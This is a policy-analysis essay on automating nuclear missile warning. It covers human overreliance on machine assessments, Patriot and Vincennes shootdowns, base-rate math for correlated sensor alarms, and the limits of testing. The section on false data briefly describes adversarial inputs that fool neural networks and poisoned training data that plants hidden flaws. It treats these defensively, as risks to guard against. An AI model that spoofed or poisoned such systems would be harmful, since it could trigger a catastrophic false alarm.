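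The fault of June 1980 lay in the connection between two posts, which has no stage of its own in the four-stage model. The row on sending the assessment exposes this fault. An analyst who filled in that row honestly in 1979 would have had to write that nobody could make the comparison. But the right row is easier to find after the accident, and the method doesn't guarantee that anyone would have thought of it beforehand.

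Interdependence analysis also changes the estimate of what automation would save. If software took over the crew's judgment about whether an attack makes sense, the stage table would show one task moving from people to a machine. But people at other posts phone the crew to ask what they think. A crew that had only watched the software would have less to tell them, so the commanders on the call would lose a check even though their own jobs had stayed the same.

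If each of the five checks took 45 seconds (an invented figure) and the crew did them one after another, they would need 3 minutes 45 seconds, more than Blair allows for the whole step. The designers would have to build some checks into the displays, have different people do checks at the same time, or decide openly which checks to drop.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers a different method that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts map who gives commands to whom, what feedback comes back and what each controller believes about the situation. They then consider what would happen if a command were missing, wrong, badly timed or in force for too long. The last possibility is easy to forget when the command is a warning. In June 1980, Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Someone therefore has to be able to reach everybody who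 acted on a warning and tell them it is over, and none of the four stages includes that task.

Both methods require far more inside knowledge than the four-stage model does, and they produce long tables and diagrams that are hard to summarise for a legislator. Jamieson and Skraaning criticised levels, but they also warned against replacing them with another single idea, such as teamwork or trust. An interdependence analysis can reveal a missing connection, but it can't predict how often a tired crew will use that connection once it exists.

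### What the model still does well

People who use the four-stage model have to say which function they want to automate, and how far. Even the Defense Science Board accepted that levels of automation had been useful for describing what was happening inside a system. *Designing by Degree* (2026) treats levels, together with patterns of teamwork, as part of a shared language for designing teams of people and machines. Such a language can be valuable even if it predicts nothing, especially when officials promise "decision support" and a "human in the loop" without saying what either would involve.

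Most of the problems with relative stages can be solved if the description also names the person whose task the machine is doing. For example, "Software will combine the satellite tracks and propose a confidence level, which the NORAD commander must approve before other posts receive it" identifies the function, the level and the person, while "AI will support commanders" is almost impossible to check. A congressional committee could use the more detailed description to ask how long the commander would have, what evidence he would see, and what STRATCOM would do with its bombers in the meantime.

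## Whether people overrule a machine's assessment

People who trust a human in the loop expect a commander to reject a machine's wrong assessment, while their critics expect the commander to accept it. Experiments can help settle this disagreement because it is about behaviour. Researchers have run them since at least 1990, mostly with simulated weapons and aircraft. In a typical experiment, the machine is usually right, but the researchers make it wrong on some trials and measure how much worse people do then.

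The most useful studies for nuclear command compare a machine that describes a situation with one that recommends what to do. If people catch wrong descriptions but follow wrong recommendations, a state can automate sensing and analysis fairly safely as long as people make the choices. The human-factors advice to use high levels of automation for sensing and analysis depends on this difference in how people respond.

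### Wrong information and wrong advice

In Crocoll and Coury's 1990 experiment, participants identified and engaged targets in a simulated air-defence task. An imperfect machine gave them either status information about a target or a recommendation about its identity. The machine's errors harmed performance more when it gave a recommendation, according to *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*.

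The recommendation in Crocoll and Coury's study was about what the target was, although researchers usually describe the study as a comparison of information with decisions. A warning system that reports "attack" also identifies something for its operators. Such a report resembles the study's recommendation more than its status information, even though the report would count as information analysis in the four-stage model.

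In the battlefield experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), wrong advice made participants less accurate, but a plain list of options did not. Good advice made them significantly faster. Speed is one of the main reasons commanders want AI, and they would give up some of that benefit by choosing the list, which is the safer display.

An experiment with pilots gives less reason to think that automated information is safe. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. A status display presents information about the ice and leaves the response to the crew, while a command display recommends what to do (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002).

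The status and command displays both helped pilots when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those with no aid. The drop was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Their result agrees with the other two experiments about which kind of error is worse, but it also shows that wrong information can do real harm. The difference from Rovira's list is probably that the icing system did more of the interpretation. It was meant to diagnose from flight data how severe the ice was and where it had formed. "Attack, high confidence" is also a diagnosis, so the icing display is the better guide to how officers might respond to it.

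Pilots also had few ways of checking the diagnosis. In a survey of 386 regional airline pilots that Bragg and colleagues describe, 93 percent said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't see the tail, and at night they may see very little. A pilot whose wings looked clean couldn't tell whether a display reporting ice on the tail was wrong. A warning crew that received only the software's conclusion would have the same problem.

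### Eighteen experiments combined

The main meta-analysis supporting the four-stage model, from 2014, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of one stage or helped with a later one. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by how automated they were and by how well people performed with them, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (one ranking reverses the other) to +1 (the rankings match).

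| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24, not quite significant |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine work and worse recovery from a breakdown. The researchers separately analyzed six experiments in which one system helped with information and another helped with choosing an action. In these, the average correlation between the amount of automation and performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. They concluded that the critical boundary lies between information analysis and decision selection, because people who no longer choose the action are much more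 vulnerable when the machine fails.

The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the meta-analysis's table of results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Tau also doesn't measure the size of a difference. If an experiment compares two systems and people do significantly worse with the more automated one, tau is −1 whether they do slightly or much worse. The researchers also looked for the boundary after seeing the main results, which makes it more likely that they found a chance pattern.

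A breakdown also differs from a wrong answer. In the breakdown tests, people had to take over and do the task by hand, so they had no bad advice to reject. In the experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues, the machine kept working but was wrong, and the figures for breakdown and awareness don't include these experiments. The evidence that wrong advice does more harm than wrong information therefore comes mainly from these experiments, which agree with one another but are few and all involve quick tactical tasks.

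Some researchers doubt that such experiments can predict much about complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose studies in power-plant simulators did not find the expected harm, think that simple and complex systems differ in kind and that complex ones are essentially unpredictable. That claim is somewhat overstated, since the pilots in the icing study were doing something close to their real job. Still, their doubts are a good reason not to treat any of these correlations as a forecast for NORAD.

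### Why advice is harder to reject

People who choose an action have to understand the situation first, but people who receive a recommendation can easily skip the step of working backwards from the action to the situation that would justify it. *Adaptive Automation* adds that a plain list of options doesn't rank them or hide the raw data, so the person has to work out what each option is worth. Someone who receives a recommendation may also stop looking for options that the machine left out.

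A duty officer who sees only "attack", without the tracks behind it, is in the same position. By this reasoning, safety depends on whether the machine has already made the judgment that the person is supposed to make, which can happen in the analysis stage as well as in the selection stage. The claim that upstream automation is safer holds for software that finds and displays evidence, but it is much weaker for software that combines the evidence into a verdict.

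The timing of a computer's help may also matter. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* describes tests of three versions of a flight-planning tool with 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. Brittle software works well until a situation arises that its designers did not anticipate, and the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. In these tests, how well that safeguard worked depended heavily on the software's role. The findings concern suggestions the computer makes early in a person's own problem-solving.

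In nuclear warning, the software's suggestion would nearly always come early, because a program could display a confidence score within seconds. Designers could hide the score until the crew had entered its own, so that the crew's view was independent and a mismatch would be a sign that something needed checking. Waiting would use up some of the crew's three minutes, and a crew that knew the score was coming might put less effort into its own answer.

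Designers can also offer help throughout a task instead of presenting a finished answer. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared the two approaches with 32 professional pilots who had to divert a flight in a realistic setting. Continuous support could help the pilots reason forwards from the situation and think beyond the limits of the system. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, although the combination could disrupt their forward reasoning.

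A warning crew that had used software of this kind to follow an adversary's missile movements all night would have its own view before any alert arrived, which should make a false alert easier to question. But if the software had been mislabelling those movements for hours, the crew's view would contain the same mistake, and the alert would seem to confirm it.

### More reliable machines, fewer checks

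In Rovira's experiment, wrong advice did more damage at 80 percent reliability than at 60. This can sound like an argument against reliable machines, but it isn't one. The share of all cases in which a person accepts a machine's error is

accepted errors = (1 − r) × f

where r is the machine's reliability and f is the share of its errors that people follow. Suppose people follow half the errors of the 60 percent machine and four-fifths of the errors of the 80 percent machine. These values of f are invented. The accepted errors are 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of cases for the first machine and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent for the second. People check the better machine less, and the combined result is still better.

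The case for reliability is even stronger when the machine is very reliable. If engineers cut the error rate to a tenth of its previous level, people can accept more errors in total only if they become more than ten times as likely to follow the errors that remain, which is impossible if they already followed more than one in ten errors.

The finding is evidence against treating the machine and the person as independent safeguards. In the invented example, people catch half of the worse machine's errors but only a fifth of the better machine's. An official who measured how often crews caught a poor machine's errors, and assumed the same rate for a good one, would overestimate how safe the good machine and its crew are together.

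Whether people overrule a machine also depends on the kind of error it makes. Experiments on alarms have found that false alarms make people less willing to act on an alert. Missed events make people stop treating silence as a sign that all is well and start keeping watch themselves. Missile warning has produced many harmless alerts and no known missed attack, so officers have more reason to doubt an alert than to doubt silence. Better software could weaken their useful habit of doubting alerts by removing most of the harmless ones.

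### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes how a Patriot shot down a British Tornado in friendly airspace on 23 March 2003. Two days later a US F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired a missile in self-defence, but the radar belonged to another Patriot battery. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a mission.

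Patriot had two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator had to approve each launch (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). In automatic mode, the operator had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision (level 6). Cummings and colleagues write that crews typically left the system in automatic mode, and that problems in this mode are believed to have caused the incidents.

The machine made its mistake earlier, in information analysis. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an Army Research Laboratory report, attributes the shootdowns to misclassified tracks. Patriot radars also had a known fault in which batteries operating close together made false targets appear on each other's screens. Fifteen seconds was not enough time to rule out a false target and also contact someone who knew whether a real one was friendly.

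The operators weren't well prepared to overrule the computer's assessments either. After its investigations, the Army admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training, that its procedures for automatic mode were unclear, and that operators often lost track of what was in the air. It judged that soldiers were "100% reliant" on the system.

The Army had reason to keep the automation on, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a human to check each one. Hawley and colleagues point out that Patriot had also engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles successfully in its automatic mode, although critics have disputed how many it hit in the 1991 war. The same mode was dangerous when the object on the screen was a friendly aircraft, and the operators had to notice the difference.

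The two shootdowns are good evidence that people under time pressure can fail to stop a machine's wrong classification. They are weaker evidence about automating analysis alone, because Patriot's automatic mode also selected the action and would carry it out unless somebody objected. Nobody proposes a nuclear system that would launch unless the president vetoed it within 15 seconds. The F-16 incident is closer to the nuclear case, since the machine only supplied information and the pilot decided what to do. He correctly believed that a radar was aiming at him but misidentified whose it was.

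### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner largely correctly and recorded that it was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data.

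Supporters of using AI in warning systems can reasonably cite this case, because the crew had better data than they used, and a program that announced "climbing, on a civilian air route" might have saved the aircraft. The case also shows why how often people overrule a machine is a poor measure of safety, since a crew can also kill people by rejecting correct readings.

Aegis displayed the altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare readings over time to see that the aircraft was climbing. An upward arrow would have been a modest form of automated analysis and would have left the crew to decide what the climb meant. The case doesn't show that the machine should have made that judgment. The crew had also mistakenly linked the airliner with a signal from an Iranian fighter, and software that accepted that link as an input could have given the captain a wrong identification with high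 confidence.

Operators can also go wrong with raw data simply because they have too much of it. Cummings and colleagues describe how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979 received hundreds of alarms in a short time. A valve had stuck open, but no instrument showed this. The operators concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored information that did not fit. People who do the analysis themselves remain prone to the errors that automation is supposed to prevent.

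### What carries over to nuclear warning

The laboratory tasks differ from missile warning in several ways, some of which would make officers rely on a machine more and others less.

| Factor | In the experiments | In US missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| How often the machine is wrong | Up to 40 percent of the time in Rovira's experiment | Unknown, but probably rarely |
| Stakes | A score or a simulated flight | Possibly a nuclear war |
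| Training | Mostly students with brief practice; some pilots and controllers | Professional crews with regular exercises |
| Number of people | Mostly individuals | Crews at several posts, commanders and the president |
| Time | Set by the experimenters | About three minutes for the first report; about seven for the president |

Crews would probably rely more on the software in daily work because its errors would be rare. If it were wrong about one event in a thousand (an invented figure), crews who assessed one event a day would see an error about once every three years, and many officers would finish a posting without seeing one. Rovira's participants received wrong advice in at least one trial in five and still followed much of it.

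But a report of a large attack is a special case, because every such report the United States has received so far has been false. An officer who knows this history will suspect the machine. Rarity therefore makes officers more likely to question a false "attack" and less likely to question a false "no attack", which looks the same as the report on any ordinary day.

Commanders probably rely less on a machine's report of attack than students rely on advice when only a few points are at stake, because a commander's mistake could help start a nuclear war. Officers in 1979 and 1980 looked for evidence before believing the warnings on their screens, as did Petrov.

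High stakes don't guarantee careful checking. Patriot crews knew that firing by mistake could kill allies and that hesitating could kill soldiers on the ground. A commander who receives a missile warning may also fear that waiting will lose the ICBMs. When either choice could be disastrous, people may find it easier to follow the machine because they can defend that choice afterwards. Laboratory experiments can't test this because they can't create stakes this high.

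Training could increase or decrease people's reliance on automation, depending on its content. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis gave participants practice with automation that failed, and other research has found that such practice changes how people use automation. Three of the 18 used experts, and their results fitted the general pattern, but three experiments are too few to show that expertise makes no difference.

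Crews practise rejecting a machine's output only if some nuclear exercises include a wrong warning. Cummings and colleagues describe another method, in which operators work without the automation for a set period each hour to keep them alert. Hawley and colleagues wrote in 2005 that designers did not yet understand well what supervising an automated air-defence system involved, or how to train people for it.

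Involving more people should reduce reliance on the machine's assessment, but only if some of them have separate evidence and a chance to use it. The experiments are least informative on this point because they mostly tested people working alone. Aboard the *Vincennes*, many people were in the same room, and one officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but the captain still fired. In a conference call between several command posts, a junior officer with doubts would have to interrupt senior officers who had all seen the same confidence score. Doubters had an easier task on 3 June 1980 because the posts' screens contradicted each other.

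The effect of time is harder to judge. A warning crew with three minutes, rather than the 15 seconds that Patriot operators had, could at least phone a radar site, which would lower its reliance on the software. But the crew might have hundreds of tracks to check instead of one. In experiments summarised by Cummings and colleagues, operators supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether events came slowly or quickly. A large attack, real or simulated, could overload a crew in the same way and leave it time to read only the software's summary.

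More detail on the screen would not solve this by itself. Military users who compared two displays for assigning missiles to missions thought the detailed one created too much work, while the graphical one did not show enough to understand the problem fully. A warning display has to avoid both faults, and in a real emergency its users would have much less time to get used to it.

Across these cases, access to independent evidence probably matters more than any of the five factors. The officers in 1980 could see that the sensors had detected nothing. The Patriot operators had no time to find out whose aircraft they were looking at, and the pilots dealing with icing could not see the tail. People who had independent evidence tended to weigh it against the machine's assessment, although the *Vincennes* crew misread theirs.

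Officers would have some evidence of their own even if software did all the sensor analysis. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a real threat. In a quiet week, that context would help officers dismiss a false alarm, since an attack would make no sense. In a crisis, it could lead officers who already feared an attack to believe a false report, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did during their battle with the gunboats.

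People are most likely to overrule a machine when it falsely reports a massive attack during a calm period and they can still see the sensor data. They are much less likely to do so in a crisis, when they see only a single combined assessment that matches what they already fear. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were corrected under the easier conditions, so they are weak evidence of whether people would overrule a machine in a crisis.

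STRATCOM could test the harder one without waiting for an accident. Organisers could set some exercises in a severe crisis, make the software's assessment wrong, and tell nobody on the call. In others they could make the assessment right but surprising. They would need to record how often crews rejected each kind of assessment, both with the sensor data visible and with it hidden. Knowing that it was an exercise would still affect the crews, but they would be the people who do the job, with about three minutes to decide.

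## Whether better sensing makes a mistaken attack judgment less likely

Better software could leave crews with fewer wrong assessments to overrule, which is the main benefit supporters expect from AI in sensing and analysis. But even if false alarms become rarer, an alarm may still be untrustworthy, because attacks are rarer still. Software that improves each sensor can also make two sensors fail together.

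### One alarm and two alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack in any given hour is one in a million, or a little under 1 percent a year. Suppose also that each sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000.

In a billion hours there would be 1,000 attacks. A satellite would detect 990 of them and also give about 100,000 false alarms. Only 990 of its 100,990 alarms would be real, so one alarm would mean about a 1 percent chance of attack. This is the base-rate problem, which also affects programs that search whole populations for a few suspects. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that such a program's flags lose their meaning when false flags far outnumber true ones, as the satellite's false alarms do by about 100 to 1.

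The false-alarm rate in this example is slightly less than one a year per sensor. *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), the companion to a study of how a false alarm could start a nuclear war, gives US figures for 1977 to 1983. Each year the United States held 43 to 255 missile display conferences for first alerts, apparently not counting routine conferences, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences for serious alarms. The invented rate is therefore close to that of serious alarms and far below that of first alerts.

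If a radar also gives an alarm in the same hour, and its false alarms are independent of the satellite's, only one in 10,000 of the satellite's 100,000 false alarms, or 10, will coincide with one from the radar. Both sensors will detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks. So about 980 of 990 double alarms are real, and the resulting chance of attack, about 99 percent, is the mathematical case for dual phenomenology.

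Suppose instead that each sensor is as accurate as before, but a tenth of false alarms strike both together. Then about 10,000 of the satellite's false alarms coincide with one from the radar. Only 980 of roughly 11,000 double alarms are real, so the chance of attack when both sound is about 9 percent.

The same steps fit in one formula:

chance of attack after two alarms = p × s² / (p × s² + f × d)

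Here p is the chance of attack in the hour, s is the share of attacks that each sensor detects, f is the chance that the first sensor gives a false alarm, and d is the chance that the second sensor gives one when the first already has. With independent sensors d is one in 10,000, and with the shared errors it is about one in ten.

Astronomers use the same reasoning. *SNEWS* describes a network that alerts observatories when several detectors register an exploding star. The target is no more than one false alarm a century. If each detector gives a false alarm once a week, requiring two alarms within ten seconds meets that target when fewer than four detectors are running. With four or more, three must agree. The calculation assumes that the false alarms are uncorrelated.

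A warning centre would also want its two sensors to report the same missile in the same place at nearly the same time. This requirement would make agreement between unrelated false alarms even rarer than the example suggests, but it would do little to filter out false alarms with a common cause, which tend to match.

### How software can link the sensors

Dual phenomenology relies on satellites and radars failing for different physical reasons. If one program interprets both kinds of data, a fault in that program can affect both interpretations.

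Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, found this risk in Chinese research on missile warning. China has built the satellites and radars it would need for dual phenomenology, yet military researchers there have worked on combining their data into a single machine-learning assessment. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails and speeds up detection. However, a fused assessment makes it harder to trace a detection back to a particular kind of sensor, and officers short of time may accept it in place of two separate confirmations. Their evidence is mostly published journal articles, so they can't say with high confidence what Chinese operators do in practice.

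Two separate programs can share errors too. If engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks, both might misread the same unusual event. A less obvious link is cueing, in which a satellite alert directs the radar software to search a particular area. This helps the radar find a real missile, but if the software also accepts weaker echoes in that area, a false satellite alert makes a false radar alarm more likely. Suppose cueing raised d from one in 10,000 to one in 100. After two alarms, the chance of an attack would then be about 50 percent instead of 99 percent.

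A second sensor also has to be working to help catch a false alarm. When the New Jersey radar gave its false alarm in 1962, the other radars were not working. Nobody had told the operators to expect a satellite either, according to notes on Scott Sagan's work in *Is There a Ghost in the Machine?* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018).

Richter and Tom describe a safeguard in which each type of sensor has its own algorithm and assessment. Crews could still have a fused picture, as long as it didn't replace the separate assessments. To keep the algorithms from making the same errors, different teams would have to train them on different data, at extra cost. Someone would also have to decide quickly what to do when the assessments conflicted.

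### How much better the software has to be

The AI that links the sensors may also produce fewer false alarms. The table shows the chance of an attack after two alarms, calculated from the numbers above.

| Share of false alarms that strike both sensors | No improvement | 10 times fewer false alarms | 100 times fewer | 1,000 times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
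| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 49% | 91% | 99% |

If the old sensors were fully independent and the new software makes them share a tenth of their false alarms, the software has to cut each sensor's false alarms a thousandfold for two alarms to be as reliable as before. Even a tenfold cut, which would be impressive engineering, would leave two alarms much less reliable than they were.

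This comparison is somewhat biased against AI, because the sensors in the old system were never fully independent. In November 1979, for example, simulated data appeared on screens at several command posts at once. If the sensors already shared one false alarm in 100, the break-even improvement would be only tenfold. In general, the break-even improvement is the new value of d divided by the old one. No government has published either value, so outsiders can't tell whether a given system would reach break-even.

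There is no such trade-off for a single sensor. In Blair's timeline, the president hears about the attack before ground radars can detect anything. A tenfold cut in the satellite's false alarms would raise the probability that an alarm signals a real attack from 1 percent to 9 percent, and a hundredfold cut would raise it to about 50 percent. Better satellite software would therefore help most in those first ten minutes, without any change to the radar.

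### Where the improvement could come from

Some of the expected gains come from specific ways of checking detections. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a program to discard false tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Richter and Tom found a Chinese proposal to combine several scans before counting a detection, which takes slightly longer but should remove many momentary flashes.

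Agahi also suggests that AI could detect a malfunction from unusual patterns in a sensor's readings. This could be the most valuable use, because it might catch faults that make several displays wrong at once. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD worried that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained sensor outage, and that it would have treated an outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. Software that traced the outage to a failed power supply would also remove this false evidence of attack.

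Fewer false tracks might also make crews more careful. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019) says that watch crews examine tracks less closely when the system keeps reporting false ones. The evidence is anecdotal, and crews that see few false tracks could also lose their useful habit of doubting alerts.

### A crisis changes the starting odds

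The one-in-a-million chance of attack affects the answer as much as the quality of the sensors does. If a crisis raised that chance to one in 1,000 per hour, a single alarm from the same satellite would mean a 91 percent chance of attack. But nobody can measure the true chance. Orlitsky argued at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) that rigorous prediction is possible for many kinds of rare event, but not for one that simply happens or doesn't, such as a nuclear war.

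Officials still have to use some estimate. Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, says NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence. In a tense period, intelligence could already be positive, so a single false alarm from the satellites or radars could be enough. This describes Cold War practice, and the rule may have changed.

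Accepting evidence from one sensor instead of two makes a mistaken attack judgment much more likely over a long crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that both the United States and Russia would want evidence from two families of sensors in calm times but would accept one in a crisis. US forces were on heightened alert for 30 days during the Cuban missile crisis. Over the same period, the illustrative sensors would have about a 13 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The chance of both giving a false alarm at the same time is about one in 140,000 if their false alarms are independent, and about one in 140 if they share a tenth of them.

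*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD data to reach a much higher figure. It estimated that if both sides were ready to launch on warning, there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis. A leader would still have to believe the alarm, and the data are 40 years old.

AI in intelligence analysis could improve the starting estimate or make it worse. The Soviet Union tried a computer model called VRYAN, which tracked the balance of forces and was meant to show leaders when they needed to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit reports that fitted what the leaders already feared, and the program's results then reinforced the fear. If a similar error today convinced officers that the odds of attack before any alarm were one in 1,000 when they were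 still one in a million, an alarm could lead them to conclude that an attack was 91 percent likely when the correct figure was 1 percent.

### What the software can learn from

A machine-learning program needs examples to learn from, and no examples of a nuclear missile attack exist. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on what reliably signals a coming first strike.

Satellites record missile tests, space launches and missiles fired in conventional wars, so engineers can train a program to recognise a launch. They have far fewer real examples of a missile heading for North America, and none of a large nuclear attack. The program therefore relies less on observation and more on simulation as its task moves from detecting a flash to identifying a missile to recognising an attack.

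Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* that if analysts are wrong about how an enemy missile burns or turns, software trained on their simulations will learn the mistake. They also give the example of software that has learned Russian and Chinese missiles too narrowly and misclassifies a new North Korean one. Signature matching has the same weakness, because it works best for missiles already in the library. A country is most likely to hide its newest missiles, so analysts would lack information about the missiles for which it mattered most.

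A program trained on wargames instead of data on leaders' decisions might predict nuclear use too often. Falcone's 2019 thesis cites a study of 26 wargames in which players used nuclear weapons twice. No president has used them in a crisis since 1945, and the person playing the president in wargames has usually been someone else.

### When 94 percent means one in 64,000

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the program is right. About 94 in 100 of the events the program labels "attack, 94 percent" should turn out to be attacks, but nobody can check this without real attacks.

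Training on simulated data can make a program's score far too high. Suppose engineers train a program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. A score of 94 percent then means that the evidence is about 16 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event (94 divided by 6). In the real world, where the odds of an attack start at one in a million, that evidence raises them to only about one in 64,000. Even a score of 99.99 percent would mean a chance of only about 1 percent. Engineers know how to correct the score, but they need the true starting odds to do it.

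Some errors in confidence scores can't be corrected. Falcone's thesis describes an image-recognition program that labelled a picture of static as a lion with 99.99 percent confidence. The program had to choose from a fixed set of labels, and the high score meant only that "lion" fitted better than the others. A warning program that had labels for only a few types of missile and a few harmless heat sources could fail in the same way when it detected something new.

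Overall accuracy also doesn't show how reliably a system detects attacks. If attacks occurred in one hour out of a million, a program that always displayed "no attack" would be right in the other 999,999 hours but miss every attack. Falcone and colleagues worry that a long run of correct "no attack" results would persuade officers that the system was more accurate than it was.

In 1983 the Soviet system reported an attack with its "highest" confidence, while Petrov, the duty officer, put the odds at 50-50. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the screen should have displayed what the satellite measured, a flash, instead of the word "launch". Petrov would have needed one more step of reasoning, but he would have known how much of the message was inference.

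### False data on purpose

An adversary can choose when to feed false data to a warning system, whereas ordinary false alarms happen at random. Falcone and colleagues describe two kinds of this deception, known as spoofing. A nuclear rival would more likely hide real missiles, to leave less time for a response. A terrorist group or a smaller state might instead fake an attack, hoping to start a war between others.

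A spoofer can also exploit neural networks by crafting data that they misidentify with high confidence, sometimes through changes too small for a person to notice. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that training could reduce this weakness but that there was no known solution. An attacker could also tamper with the training data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that poisoned data can introduce a hidden flaw, which could go unnoticed because large models are opaque.

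It is hard to spoof two physically different sensors at the same moment, but it may be easier to spoof one fusion program that reads both. In such an attack, d in the formula would be close to 1, since the attacker would intend both alarms to sound. Falcone and colleagues concede that a convincing false signal across several systems would be a problem even for the policy they prefer, Winnefeld's "decide under attack".

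### Missed attacks

Every rule that reduces false alarms makes a missed attack more likely. Requiring an alarm from both illustrative sensors would miss about 2 percent of attacks, while accepting an alarm from either would miss only one in 10,000 but produce nearly two false alarms a year. Raising the threshold for a single sensor has a similar effect, and *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* notes that at high thresholds the lost detections begin to cancel out the benefit.

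Countries weigh missed attacks and false alarms differently. Richter and Tom cite an analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which Chinese experts worried mainly about missed attacks, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. The Chinese concern makes sense for a country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike, but the United States could still retaliate from its submarines.

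Shared errors also make missed attacks more likely. If either sensor can raise the alarm, one may detect what the other misses. Software that dismissed an unfamiliar missile in both channels would remove that protection. Cruise missiles are the most likely to be missed, because their engines give off much less infrared radiation than a ballistic missile's rocket. Better sensors might help more with cruise missiles than better interpretation would.

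Designers can set different thresholds for different responses. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* notes that most fire alarms are false and that people accept them because the inconvenience is small. A weak satellite signal could likewise be enough to make a crew check the radars but not enough to start a conference. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) also weighs lead time, since a warning that arrives too late for the planned response is of little use.

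### Which tests could show reliability

If n independent trials produce no failures, there is 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This rule of thumb can be used to estimate how much testing each claim needs.

| Claim about the software | Test | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| It detects at least 99 percent of missile launches | Compare its output with known launches | About 300 launches |
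| One channel's satellite or radar software gives a false alarm less than once in 10,000 hours | Run it beside the present system without showing crews the output | 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years |
| A fault in one channel sets off the other less than once in 100 times | Put false data into one channel deliberately | About 300 faults |
| Both channels give a false alarm together less than once in 100 million hours | Watch and wait | 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years |
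| It recognises a real nuclear attack | None available | None available |

The first three tests are practical, and engineers could shorten the second by replaying years of stored sensor data, but nobody can run the fourth. Simulation could produce 300 million hours of data quickly, but it would show only how the software handles faults that its designers had imagined. Before June 1980, for example, designers had not anticipated that a cheap chip would turn zeros into 2s.

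Engineers could instead measure each channel's false-alarm rate and multiply the two. This easily gives one in 100 million, but it assumes that the channels' false alarms are independent, which is what the engineers need to prove. Hayes (2026) argues in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that official methods for estimating the reliability of US command procedures and weapons may give commanders false confidence. Multiplying false-alarm rates without testing for independence could do the same for warning.

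The history of false alarms doesn't settle the question, because each false alarm that officers caught is evidence both that the safeguards work and that the warnings fail. Scott Sagan has called this "the catch 22 of close calls", according to the Hudson Institute.

Introducing faults deliberately is the most informative test because it measures d directly. A single fault that sets off both channels proves that they are linked, but even 300 faults that don't spread would prove only that those kinds of fault stay contained. The Federation of American Scientists' memo also proposes simulated attacks by hostile experts and trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Even good results would apply only to the version tested. If engineers retrain the software to recognise a new missile, its errors may change, and the three and a half years start again.

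## Whether laws and pledges can draw a line between stages

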